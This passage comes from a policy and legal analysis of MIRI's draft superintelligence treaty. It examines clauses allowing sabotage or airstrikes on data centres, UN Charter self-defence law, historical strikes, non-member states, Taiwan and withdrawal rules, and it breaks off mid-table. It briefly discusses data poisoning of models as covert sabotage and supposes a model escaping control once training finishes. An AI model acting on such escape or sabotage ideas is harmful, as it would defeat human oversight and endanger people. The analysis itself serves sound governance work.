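Foreign ownership complicates this further. Investment treaties often let a foreign company claim compensation from a government that expropriates its property, and the company might do so even if the council had ordered the surrender. The MIRI agreement would also give the owner's home government a say if it sat on the council. The United States could veto an order that would take an American cloud company's chips in a third country, while a local firm in that country would have no such protection.

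Hospitals and firms that use the chips have the least protection. Parties that take Protective Actions must minimise harm to civilians and essential services wherever practical, but Article XI has no such rule for a surrender. A council that ordered a data centre's chips into storage would therefore not have to consider the patients who depended on them, although a government that raided the data centre would. Parties also aim to keep AI chips apart from other computers, which would protect a hospital's patient records but not an AI model that reads its scans.

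The council could let the chips keep running existing models over slow connections, under foreign supervision, while essential users moved to another data centre. Ansari warns that slow connections are becoming less of a barrier to training, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet links. So inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing until the last user had left.

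## Sabotage and military force

Article XII of both MIRI drafts lets any party sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware behind a suspected attempt to build superintelligence. That party can act on its own judgement, without a finding of breach. The compute-cap treaty and the conditional treaty have no such clause.

### From a magazine article to a treaty clause

Yudkowsky brought the idea to public attention in March 2023 with a TIME article calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A reporter asked about the article at a White House press briefing, and critics accused him of calling for violence or even nuclear war.

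The forum post *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces Eliezer Yudkowsky's replies to his critics. He argued that every law and effective treaty ultimately rests on force, and that it is more honest to admit this. He denied proposing nuclear strikes and said he meant that allied countries should destroy a rogue data centre with conventional weapons, even if its government threatened nuclear retaliation. He agreed that attacking a country that had never signed the treaty would be "extraordinary", but cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent.

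In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI chief executive's house, days after someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre project, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay from the same year, Yudkowsky argued that attacks by individuals can't stop superintelligence, because other companies and researchers would carry on. He contrasted such attacks with lawful force, which comes from a few known sources and which people can predict and avoid.

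Article XII doesn't fit that description very well. If nearly every country joined, some 190 governments could each decide, by their own standards of evidence, that a data centre was a threat.

### The nine paragraphs

The two versions of the article are almost identical until the last paragraph.

| Paragraph | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, and self-defence may require acting first |
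| 2 | A party may act on credible evidence if the action is necessary and proportionate, after milder measures except in emergencies |
| 3 | Examples of permitted means: cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters, military strikes, disabling facilities |
| 4 | Parties minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" |
| 5 | No annexation, regime change, resource extraction or wider military aims |
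| 6 | The attacker publishes its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping |
| 7 | The action ends once the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, someone verifies that the chips are surrendered or destroyed, or the attacker decides that the threat has abated |
| 8 | Other parties don't retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression |
| 9 | The Executive Council reviews each action and may respond to misuse under Article XI |

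Neither draft defines "credible evidence", and the public statement doesn't have to include any evidence. The evidence must show that someone is conducting, or "imminently intends" to conduct, activities aimed at superintelligence, so this test could be met while superintelligence is still years away. The presumption of aim makes the test even easier to meet, since an unauthorised training run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would count as such an activity.

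Honest intelligence officers could easily make mistakes under this test. Suppose one of 200 suspicious buildings hides a cluster, and they would flag a building with a cluster 95% of the time and a building without one 2% of the time (both rates are invented). They would flag about five buildings, and about four of those would have no cluster. An inspection could show which one did, but inspections aren't among the milder measures that paragraph 2 lists.

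How much force the proportionality requirement allows depends on what a government compares the force with. The text refers to actions "necessary and proportionate to prevent activities", which suggests using no more force than it takes to stop the training. If cutting a power line would do that, bombing the building would be excessive. But a government could instead weigh the force against the danger in paragraph 1, a threat to the life of all people, and the requirement would then rule out almost no attack. A strike that killed 1,000 people would seem proportionate even if it reduced the risk of extinction by only one in a million, because with eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 8,000 lives on average.

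The article's list of means isn't exhaustive, and nothing in the article rules out nuclear weapons or the killing of researchers, although all of its examples concern hardware and facilities. Israel killed several nuclear scientists during its attacks on Iran in June 2025, so the concern about researchers is realistic. Yudkowsky has defended the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons and writes that a conventional missile would be enough. The drafters could rule out nuclear weapons and the killing of researchers without giving up anything they seem to want.

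The promise not to retaliate covers only "measured" actions that meet the other requirements. A government whose data centre has been bombed will judge for itself, probably within hours, whether the attack was measured. If the attack did meet the requirements, the promise, read literally, would forbid the government to shoot down the bombers, since that is also a use of force.

Ending an attack could be difficult under the MIRI agreement. If the United States were bombing Chinese data centres, it could veto the technical body's certification that the dangerous activity had stopped, and it could also block certification by the council. China could still surrender or destroy the chips, but the draft doesn't specify who would verify this. In the book draft, the agency issues the certificate and no single member has a veto.

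### Judging one's own attack

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave force implicit, but they made it explicit because they consider the threat of force central to the agreement and think it deters better when its terms are clear. An explicit clause can also limit when and how parties use force. Scher and colleagues accept that states will defend themselves whatever an agreement says.

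Others besides MIRI also expect that states would act anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that China or Russia might threaten the same in return. If states would act anyway, Article XII's ban on annexation and its duty to state conditions for stopping are better than no rules.

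However, a written permission also gives a government something to cite when it has other motives. One precedent is the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus, which allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act alone if joint action proved impossible, with the "sole aim" of restoring the constitutional order. Turkey invoked it in July 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkey launched a second offensive in August, and its troops still hold more than a third of the island. Article XII of the draft treaty similarly restricts the aims of any action, and it also leaves the first judgement to the state that wants to act.

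Review after an attack is meant to guard against the use of pretexts. In the MIRI book draft, a majority of the 15-member council can find that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. The council also reports to the conference of all parties, so every member government would at least hear about the case.

Under the MIRI agreement, a finding of misuse requires consensus, so the United States and China, the two governments best able to carry out attacks on data centres, could each block a finding against itself. If the United States destroyed a data centre in Brazil and inspectors later found that it had only been running old models, Brazil could complain under Article XI, but the United States could block the finding. Other countries could not block findings in this way, so if Brazil attacked an American data centre by mistake, the United States and China could condemn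 it together.

Neither version sets a deadline for the review or specifies whether an attack counts as justified if the council reaches no decision. The possible responses don't fit the offence very well. For example, the council could take away the attacker's AI chips, but Article XI doesn't mention compensation for the people whose building was destroyed.

The MIRI agreement would protect third countries better if it treated an attack as misuse unless the council endorsed it within, say, 14 days. The United States would then need China's consent to justify striking Brazil. This wouldn't work if one council member attacked the other, because the victim could always withhold its consent. In those cases, the agreement could at least require the attacker to show its evidence to the technical body within two days.

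### Self-defence under the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, lists three exceptions: the consent of the affected state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Article XII relies on self-defence and cites Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs".

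The Security Council has more freedom than individual states. *Internet Attacks*, a paper on rules for computer warfare, explains that the Council can authorise force against a threat to peace even if nobody has attacked. But any permanent member could veto the resolution, as with sanctions.

Corn and Jensen examined whether China's development of AI could justify self-defence by the United States, and concluded that it was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force. They were writing about competition for military and economic advantage, and MIRI could fairly reply that they hadn't considered a machine that would kill everyone. But in MIRI's scenario the builders make a catastrophic mistake that kills them too. A government that endangers its neighbours by mistake is not obviously attacking them, any more than the Soviet Union attacked Sweden when the Chernobyl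 reactor exploded.

Under international law, a state that acts to avert an accidental disaster can also plead necessity. In 1967 the British air force bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that had run aground off Cornwall outside British waters, to burn its oil before more reached the coast. No government protested. This is probably the closest legal analogy to destroying a dangerous machine that nobody meant as a weapon. However, the tanker was an abandoned wreck, not a guarded building on another country's territory. Necessity also can't excuse aggression, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that states cannot set aside by agreement.

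Even if superintelligence counted as an armed attack, it would have to be imminent to justify force in self-defence. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Early in a 58-day training run, other states would still have time to deliberate, so using force then would be hard to justify under this test.

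Lawyers disagree about how imminent an attack must be before a state may use force in self-defence. Some read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and hold that the attack must already have begun. Others accept self-defence shortly before an attack. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government legal adviser, set out a broader view for attacks by terrorist groups, under which a state may also take into account how probable and how large the attack is, and whether there will be another chance to prevent it. Some lawyers have also proposed relaxing the imminence requirement for attacks by AI-controlled machines.

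MIRI's best argument would rest on Bethlehem's factors. If a model could escape control as soon as training finished, the last days of the run might be the last opportunity to act, and the harm could hardly be larger. The probability of that harm would still be in dispute, since experts disagree about whether any particular run would produce superintelligence. A government that attacked on the first day, or before the chips were switched on, would also have trouble showing that it had no other chance to act. The broad view therefore supports a late strike better than an early one, although an early strike is much more likely to destroy the only copy of the model.

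Force used in self-defence also can't be retaliatory or punitive under customary law, as *Internet Attacks* notes. Article XI of the MIRI drafts nevertheless includes Protective Actions among the council's responses to a violation, without requiring that the danger still exist. If a government had finished a forbidden run, deleted the model and given up its chips, bombing the building that had housed them would be hard to describe as self-defence.

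### Sabotage that isn't force

Some cyber operations might avoid these problems. Corn and Jensen thought data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, would probably not count as a use of force. Data poisoning could still be unlawful if it coerced another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. But they found no general rule against sabotage, and concluded that carefully designed operations could slow Chinese AI development without violating international law.

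Poisoning is attractive to a government that wants to delay a training run quietly. Secrecy would conflict with the public statement that MIRI's draft calls for, although the draft lets the attacker postpone the statement until "security permits". Poisoning could also leave the developer with a large model that behaves unpredictably, and MIRI would presumably prefer that the model didn't exist.

In the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law of cyber warfare, international experts agreed that a cyber operation could be grave enough to count as an armed attack. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017) reports that they considered a use of force grave enough if it injured people or damaged property. If so, a cyber operation that burned out 10,000 chips could give the target a right of self-defence, even though the training run hadn't given the attacker one.

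### Consent in advance

Since self-defence is a doubtful justification for force, the drafters might do better to rely on consent. A state can invite foreign troops onto its territory, and it can arguably agree by treaty to future intervention. The closest precedent is the African Union's founding treaty of 2000, which gives the Union a right under Article 4(h) to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity.

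Under Article 4(h), only the assembly of African heads of state can decide to intervene. It has never used the power. In December 2015 the African Union's Peace and Security Council proposed sending 5,000 troops to Burundi and raised the possibility of using Article 4(h) if the government refused, but the assembly declined to send them without Burundi's agreement. Lawyers dispute whether the Union would need the approval of the UN Security Council, which the UN Charter requires for enforcement action by regional organisations.

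MIRI's Article XII "authorizes" Protective Actions and has parties agree not to treat them as aggression, but it doesn't state that each party consents to force on its own territory. A government under attack would surely argue that it hadn't consented or had withdrawn its consent. An explicit, narrow clause would make consent harder to deny. For instance, each party could consent to the destruction of AI chips at a named site after the council had found a breach and the government had refused to switch the chips off.

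Two further rules limit what any such clause can do. Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter duties priority over those in other treaties, so Article XII can't make force lawful if the Charter prohibits it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. The UN's International Law Commission listed the prohibition of aggression among those norms in 2022. Lawyers disagree about whether those norms also prohibit lesser uses of force.

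If there were a conflict, the Vienna Convention wouldn't allow states to save the rest of the treaty, so an unlawful Article XII could also invalidate the training limits and inspections. A government that wanted to escape those limits could therefore argue that Article XII is unlawful.

Judges would probably try to avoid that result. Because Article XII cites Article 51, they could interpret it as permitting only the force that the Charter already permits. The treaty would survive, but Article XII would give nobody any new authority to attack. Scher and colleagues could remove most of the risk by adding the words "consistent with the Charter of the United Nations", or by moving Protective Actions to a separate protocol whose failure wouldn't affect the main agreement. The added words would have a drawback for them, because they want parties to feel free to act early.

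### What earlier attacks achieved

MIRI's notes mention several operations against nuclear and other weapons programmes as precedents, but they say little about how much time those operations gained.

Stuxnet, a computer worm attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around the end of 2009. Obama administration officials estimated that it and related sabotage had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Outside researchers were more doubtful because Iran replaced the machines within months and its output of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere.

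Operation Desert Fox was a four-day American and British bombing campaign against Iraq in December 1998. American commanders thought it had set back Iraq's missile programme by a year or two. UN inspectors, the attackers' best source of evidence, left just before the bombing and didn't return for almost four years. By the time of the bombing, Iraq had already got rid of most of the weapons the attackers feared.

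The June 2025 strikes on Iran did much more physical damage. The IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before Israel attacked, but that finding did not authorise anyone to use force. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

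The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, on a far larger scale, and Iran's supreme leader was among the dead. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* criticises the war as an attempt at regime change, which Article XII expressly forbids. Yet the sequence of attacks began with strikes on nuclear facilities of the kind that MIRI cites as a precedent.

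Israel's strike on Osirak is also a weaker example than Yudkowsky suggests. He argues that without it, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues instead that the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to begin a serious secret weapons programme. The strike is a precedent for states using force this way, but it doesn't show that the law allows it, since the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

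An attack on a data centre might gain more or less time than these did, depending on what survives. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. Suppose a strike destroys 100,000 H100s on day 40 of a 58-day run. If the violator has a recent copy and another cluster of the same size, it can finish the run in 18 more days. If it has a recent copy but just 10,000 chips left, finishing would take 180 days. If it has no copy, starting again on those 10,000 chips would take 580 days.

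Chips destroyed in a strike should be harder to replace than centrifuges, which Iran could build itself, because few companies can make advanced AI chips and MIRI's draft treaty would track their sales. A strike could therefore delay the violator for a long time if other governments had already found most of its chips. If they hadn't, they might destroy the one cluster they could watch and, as in Iraq, lose access to the rest of the country.

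### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Iran carried out the first known military strikes on large commercial data centres on 1 March 2026, the day after the new war began. Its drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a third site, in Bahrain, was damaged, apparently by a drone that landed nearby. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that people in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps and that service was still disrupted ten days later.

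Iranian state television claimed that the drone attacks on data centres were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. Iran wasn't trying to stop a training run, but the attacks show that cheap drones can put a large data centre out of action. That matters for a treaty that asks states to gather their chips at declared addresses.

They also raise a legal problem for Protective Actions. Once one state bombs another, the law of armed conflict applies, whether or not the attacker had a right to start. According to Just Security, that law makes a data centre a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat it as civilian. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) finds that commercial data centres can become military targets in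 some circumstances, but that the public record doesn't establish that the strikes on Amazon were lawful.

A private laboratory training a general-purpose model might fail that test. Its owners may want to sell the model to office workers, and preventing human extinction isn't clearly a military advantage. The laboratory would be more likely to meet the test if the armed forces planned to use the model. Article XII has no such test, so a strike could comply with MIRI's treaty and still be an unlawful attack on a civilian building.

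MIRI's rule on collateral harm is also weaker than existing law. It requires parties to minimise harm "subject to mission requirements", whereas the law of armed conflict prohibits any attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm, even if the mission requires it. Governments disagree about how to count that harm when civilian and military users share a building. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as a target, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would also weigh the loss of the civilian servers inside.

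Separate buildings reduce the problem. Microsoft reserves two of its American cloud regions for the Pentagon, as The Intercept (2026) reports, and MIRI's Article V would keep AI chips apart from most other computers. But many hospitals and banks now run their AI services on the same chips that could train a forbidden model. Even an accident at a shared site can affect many people. A fire at one French data centre in 2021 took down 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). A government planning a strike would need to know who else was using the building, but neither draft requires it to ask the technical body, which may be the only organisation able to tell it.

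## States that stay out or withdraw

Article XII of both MIRI drafts lets parties sabotage or bomb data centres in countries that never agreed to the treaty, as well as in member countries, which accept the article by joining. MIRI aims several clauses at non-members because a single country with enough chips could defeat a halt that every other country obeyed.

### How many chips outsiders have

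India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea left it. All four built nuclear weapons, but the treaty still gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. On MIRI's assumptions, an AI halt with four such exceptions would have failed. Scher and colleagues consider the danger from one superintelligence built by an outsider comparable to "a mass thermonuclear exchange".

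Most AI chips are in the two countries that would lead the coalition. In the research group Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in March 2025, China had about 15%, and all other countries had roughly 10%. These shares are uncertain because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total, and they are now well over a year old.

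Other countries have been buying more chips since then. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips each to a company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. A full batch would equal about 80,000 H100s. A training run using one batch could cross MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours and reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 73 days.

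Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to attract nearly every other country with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and to put economic pressure on those that are reluctant. This would plausibly work on a country that has few chips and can't make its own. But a country that already had 80,000 H100-equivalents could refuse to join, at least until the chips wore out.

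### MIRI's clauses on outsiders

Article I reserves chip factories, as well as powerful AI chips, for parties. Articles V and VII set out the supervision they accept in return, and Article VI contains the embargo itself. Any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-party, or to a company outside the parties' territory, has a "presumption of denial". (Article I of the MIRI agreement refers to Articles V and VII for this rule but not to VI. This is probably a slip, since the book draft lists all three.)

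Article VI also covers chips that have nothing to do with AI. Parties need the technical body's authorisation to sell outsiders any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, a level that manufacturers reached around 2011. Most phones and laptops contain such chips. The drafts don't specify whether selling a phone counts as transferring the chip inside it, but if it does, much of an outsider's electronics trade would need the technical body's authorisation.

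As one deliberate exception to the embargo, people in non-party states could still rent AI chips located in a party's territory, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips anyway. The notes on the *If Anyone Builds It* website add that parties could ban these rentals too, or even block outsiders from using AI models over the internet.

Article X encourages parties to help one another spy on non-parties for signs of secret projects, but doesn't require it. The Executive Council may also ask a non-party for information. Unlike parties, non-parties haven't promised not to hide from satellites, so the treaty wouldn't bar them from putting up decoys.

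Article XII applies to any state, "whether a Party or a non-Party", that pursues superintelligence "in violation of" the treaty's main articles. Read literally, the second phrase excludes non-parties, because a state can't violate a treaty it never joined. The drafters clearly meant activities that would violate those articles if a party carried them out, and they could easily change the wording to say so.

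### What parties may do without an outsider's consent

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can't bind outside states without their consent. That consent must be express and in writing. Article I of the MIRI drafts therefore can't take away an outside state's right to own AI chips. It can only oblige parties to stop supplying chips to that state.

| Measure against an outsider | Legal basis it needs |
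|---|---|
| Refusing to sell it chips | None, unless a trade agreement promises access |
| Watching it from satellites | None |
| Freezing its government's assets | An earlier wrong by the outsider, or a Security Council decision |
| Inspecting its data centres | Its consent, or a Security Council decision |
| Attacking its data centres | Self-defence, or Security Council authorisation |

The embargo has a fairly strong legal basis. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a state may stop trading with another whenever it likes, unless a treaty requires it to continue. World Trade Organization rules restrict export bans between members, but they include an exception for essential security interests, and governments already use that exception to justify export controls on chips.

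A coalition of treaty members would find it hard to justify freezing the assets of a state outside the treaty. International law allows countermeasures only in response to a breach, and such a state does not breach the treaty by training a large model. The coalition would have to show that the state broke a rule that binds all states. The best candidate comes from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The coalition could argue that hosting a dangerous training run breaks this rule. It would then have to prove the danger, because a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP does not bind a state that never accepted it.

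Inspections also need a country's consent. Article X requires "the nation in which the site is present" to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The word "nation" seems to include countries outside the treaty, but they could lawfully refuse. The UN Security Council could require every country to admit inspectors. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all UN members, including those outside the weapons treaties, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups. A similar resolution on AI chips would do more to bind countries outside the treaty than anything in the MIRI drafts, if no permanent member vetoed it.

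### No hearing for outsiders

Article XI lets one party complain about another. A state outside the treaty can't use this procedure, and a party that suspected such a state could skip it and go straight to Article XII. That state would then not get the five days for clarification that a member accused of the same thing would get.

A state outside the treaty has no right to submit evidence when the Executive Council reviews an attack on that state. It also hasn't agreed to Article XII's promise not to retaliate, so it could treat an attack as an act of war. This risk gives the coalition a practical reason to hear from the state before attacking.

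The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model. When chemical weapons are allegedly used in a country outside the Convention, the OPCW must lend its experts to the UN Secretary-General if he asks. OPCW experts worked in Syria on this basis in August 2013, a few weeks before Syria joined. The MIRI drafts could include a similar provision inviting a state outside the treaty to answer an allegation within five days and to admit a UN team. The Vienna Convention would allow this, because a treaty may give outside states a right that they are free to decline.

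### One project in three countries

Suppose that Canada and Portugal have joined the MIRI agreement but Kazakhstan hasn't. A Canadian company rents 10,000 H100s in Kazakhstan, and its engineers operate them from Portugal. Which government is in breach depends on what the engineers are doing.

If the engineers are testing a banned training method, Article VIII applies. Portugal would then be in breach for failing to prevent banned research on its territory, even if it knew nothing about them.

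It is less clear whether Canada is in breach. Article VIII(4) forbids parties to fund or supervise banned research, but here the company did so, not the Canadian government. If Canada is also responsible for its companies' share of the work, as the drafters intended, it is in breach too. The drafters should state the duty to prevent such assistance in the article itself.

Kazakhstan is hosting the research, which is also on the list in Article VIII(4), but it has broken no promise. A party that sold it the chips without authorisation after the agreement took effect would have breached Article VI.

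If the engineers are instead using well-known methods to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, an accuser would have to rely on Article IV, because Article VIII(4) covers only banned research. Article IV bars a party from letting "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed the training limit.

| State | Banned research | Training run above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (the company) | Probably in breach | In breach if it permitted the run, unless a foreign subsidiary conducted it |
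| Portugal (the engineers) | In breach | In breach if it permitted the run |
| Kazakhstan (the chips) | No breach | No breach |

The company could use an obvious loophole by setting up a Kazakh subsidiary to rent the chips and hire the engineers. Canada could then argue that the subsidiary was outside its jurisdiction. Canada also wouldn't have to register the chips, since Article V covers only clusters within a party's jurisdiction.

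The drafters could close much of this gap by applying the list in Article VIII(4) to forbidden training as well as banned research. They could also borrow a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members must make it a crime for their citizens to violate its prohibitions anywhere in the world. Canadian managers would then risk prosecution at home regardless of who held the lease in Kazakhstan. The Convention's rule covers only individuals, so the drafters would have to add companies and the subsidiaries they control.

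### Trade as a reason to join

The other proposals contain much less about outsiders. The Existential Risk Observatory expects the most powerful members of its conditional treaty to make sure that nobody builds uncontrollable AI elsewhere, but doesn't explain how. Miotti's compute-cap treaty could start with two members, leaving some 190 countries outside. Its ban on transferring forbidden AI systems would presumably stop members from giving such systems to outsiders, but not stop outsiders from training their own. PauseAI wants every UN member to sign, which would solve the problem if they all did. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* comes closest to MIRI's approach by proposing to reserve markets and advanced chips for countries that comply.

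The Montreal Protocol shows that restricting trade with non-members can work. Its members had to stop importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members by 1990 and stop exporting those chemicals to non-members by 1993. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and customers. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars that used these chemicals, joined in 1992, partly because of the trade limits. Every UN member has since joined.

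MIRI's proposed embargo could at first be even more effective than the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, because so few companies make advanced AI chips. But most governments that stayed out of the protocol wanted cheap refrigeration, and chemical companies soon offered substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A government that stays out of an AI treaty because it wants superintelligence may accept losing a lot of trade. It may also start making its own chips, as China began to do under American export controls.

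The Protocol also had an exception that the MIRI drafts lack. Members could trade normally with a non-party if a meeting of the members found that it was complying with the limits and had supplied the data to prove it. This rewarded governments that complied even if they couldn't or wouldn't sign.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most important candidate for such an exception. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. China, which claims Taiwan, would have a seat on the Executive Council under either MIRI draft.

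The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. Taiwan considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. The government in Taipei signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the UN, which it lost in 1971. Both MIRI texts are therefore not quite right to describe Taiwan as following the treaty without having signed it. The three-way agreement preserved duties that Taiwan had already accepted, whereas an AI treaty would have to create new ones, and China would have to tolerate the negotiations.

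Taiwan continued secret weapons research under the nuclear arrangement until 1988, when a senior nuclear scientist defected to the United States and Washington forced the programme to close. American pressure might work again, but China would have to trust the United States to apply it.

A declaration that Taiwan follows the treaty's principles would also leave Taiwan outside the treaty. Article VI would create a presumption against selling it the Dutch lithography machines that TSMC needs, and Article I would reserve advanced chipmaking for parties. China, as a party, could reply that Taiwan is part of its territory, but Beijing would then be responsible for admitting inspectors to factories it doesn't control.

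Article XII creates a greater danger for Taiwan. China could claim to have credible evidence of a secret AI project there and attack a data centre or a chip factory. Under the MIRI agreement, China could then block a finding that it had misused force.

Treaty drafters have included Taiwan without deciding whether it is a state. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and to the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western Pacific as a "fishing entity". China is a member of both. An AI treaty could create a similar category for chip-producing territories, which would accept the same inspections as parties and receive the same access to equipment and protection from force.

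### The rules for leaving

Both MIRI drafts last indefinitely, but Article XV lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Arms control treaties commonly include this clause, and the departing government judges for itself whether it applies. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Finke considers perhaps the closest model for an AI agreement, had the same clause and required six months' notice. The NPT requires three months and the MIRI drafts require twelve.

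During those twelve months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it won't be able to build dangerous AI afterwards. It must send its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad or disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in older treaties, but they argue that a state that left with its chips might start a race, and other states might then withdraw too.

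Article VI also limits what a state could take with it if it withdrew. Chipmaking equipment lasts much longer than chips, so a party needs approval to sell it to another party, and that approval depends partly on the risk that the buyer will withdraw. The MIRI agreement lets the Executive Council cap the world's yearly production of AI chips to prevent any party from stockpiling them before it withdraws.

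The agreement's rules work badly if the United States or China leaves. The Executive Council must approve where the chips go, and the departing power could veto every destination until its last day as a member. Unless the two had already added other countries, the remaining power would then be the council's only member and could amend the agreement and direct the technical body without consulting anyone.

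### North Korea's exit from the NPT

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors, and the following month it announced that it was leaving with one day's notice, on the grounds that it had already served the rest in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

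The NPT did not require a departing state to give anything up. North Korea kept its reactor and about 8,000 spent fuel rods, from which it could extract plutonium for bombs. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Five days later, the Security Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718, three years and nine months after North Korea's withdrawal. A state with 100,000 H100s could complete more than 20 training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three years and nine months.

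Scher and colleagues cite Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea, as a precedent for taking Protective Actions against a state that has left the treaty. This stretches the precedent, since the resolution didn't authorise force. It is good evidence that leaving a treaty doesn't protect a UN member from the Security Council, but it gives individual governments no right to attack. Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions didn't stop North Korea's weapons programme.

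### Leaving with the chips

Article XV sets no deadlines within the twelve months. A government could give notice, promise to ship its chips in the final month, and then refuse. If the refusal came in the last week, the coalition would barely have time for a complaint and an inspection before the state ceased to be a party and Article XI no longer covered it.

A state that withdraws after a breach remains responsible for it under the Vienna Convention, so other parties could keep its assets frozen until it gave up the chips. In this respect, a former member is in a weaker legal position than a country that never joined, which might make a cautious government hesitate to sign.

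It is less certain that other governments could use force against the state. Article XV still allows Protective Actions against a former party if there is credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence. Keeping 100,000 chips in a warehouse, or using them to run old models, isn't obviously such an activity. Other governments might argue that a state would defy the treaty to keep chips only if it intended to train with them, but they would be inferring a motive from possession. If they waited for better evidence, they might have only the 58 days of a training run to find it and act.

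The drafters could reduce the problem by requiring a departing state to switch off its covered clusters within 30 days of giving notice and surrender them within six months. A refusal would then be obvious while the state was still a party. They could also delay the withdrawal until inspectors certify that the chips have been removed. International law allows this because a treaty's own terms govern how its members leave. But governments might refuse to sign a treaty they could leave only with an inspector's permission, especially if a rival could tell the inspector to withhold it.

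Chip contracts could give the seller the right to demand the chips back if the buyer left the treaty. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to reserve the same right against buyers that left the NPT. A determined government would ignore the condition, but the seller would still have a contractual claim to the chips after the buyer withdrew.

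## Whether the responses would deter a major power

The United States and China would be the hardest states to deter from cheating. Both have nuclear weapons, together they own most of the world's AI chips, and no coalition could enforce much without their help. If one of them broke the MIRI agreement, it could also veto any finding that it had done so, and the other would have to respond largely on its own.

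### A simple model

Suppose a government gains V if a secret project succeeds, loses L if other states stop it, and gets C if it complies. If q is the chance that others detect the project and stop it in time, violating the treaty pays when

(1 − q)V − qL > C

With illustrative values of V = 100, L = 50 and C = 40, the break-even value of q is (V − C) ÷ (V + L) = 60 ÷ 150 = 0.4. A government that thinks q is lower than that will cheat.

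q is the chance that other states detect the project multiplied by the chance that they respond effectively once they have detected it.

| Chance of detection | Chance of effective response | q | Expected value of violating | Does it beat complying (40)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
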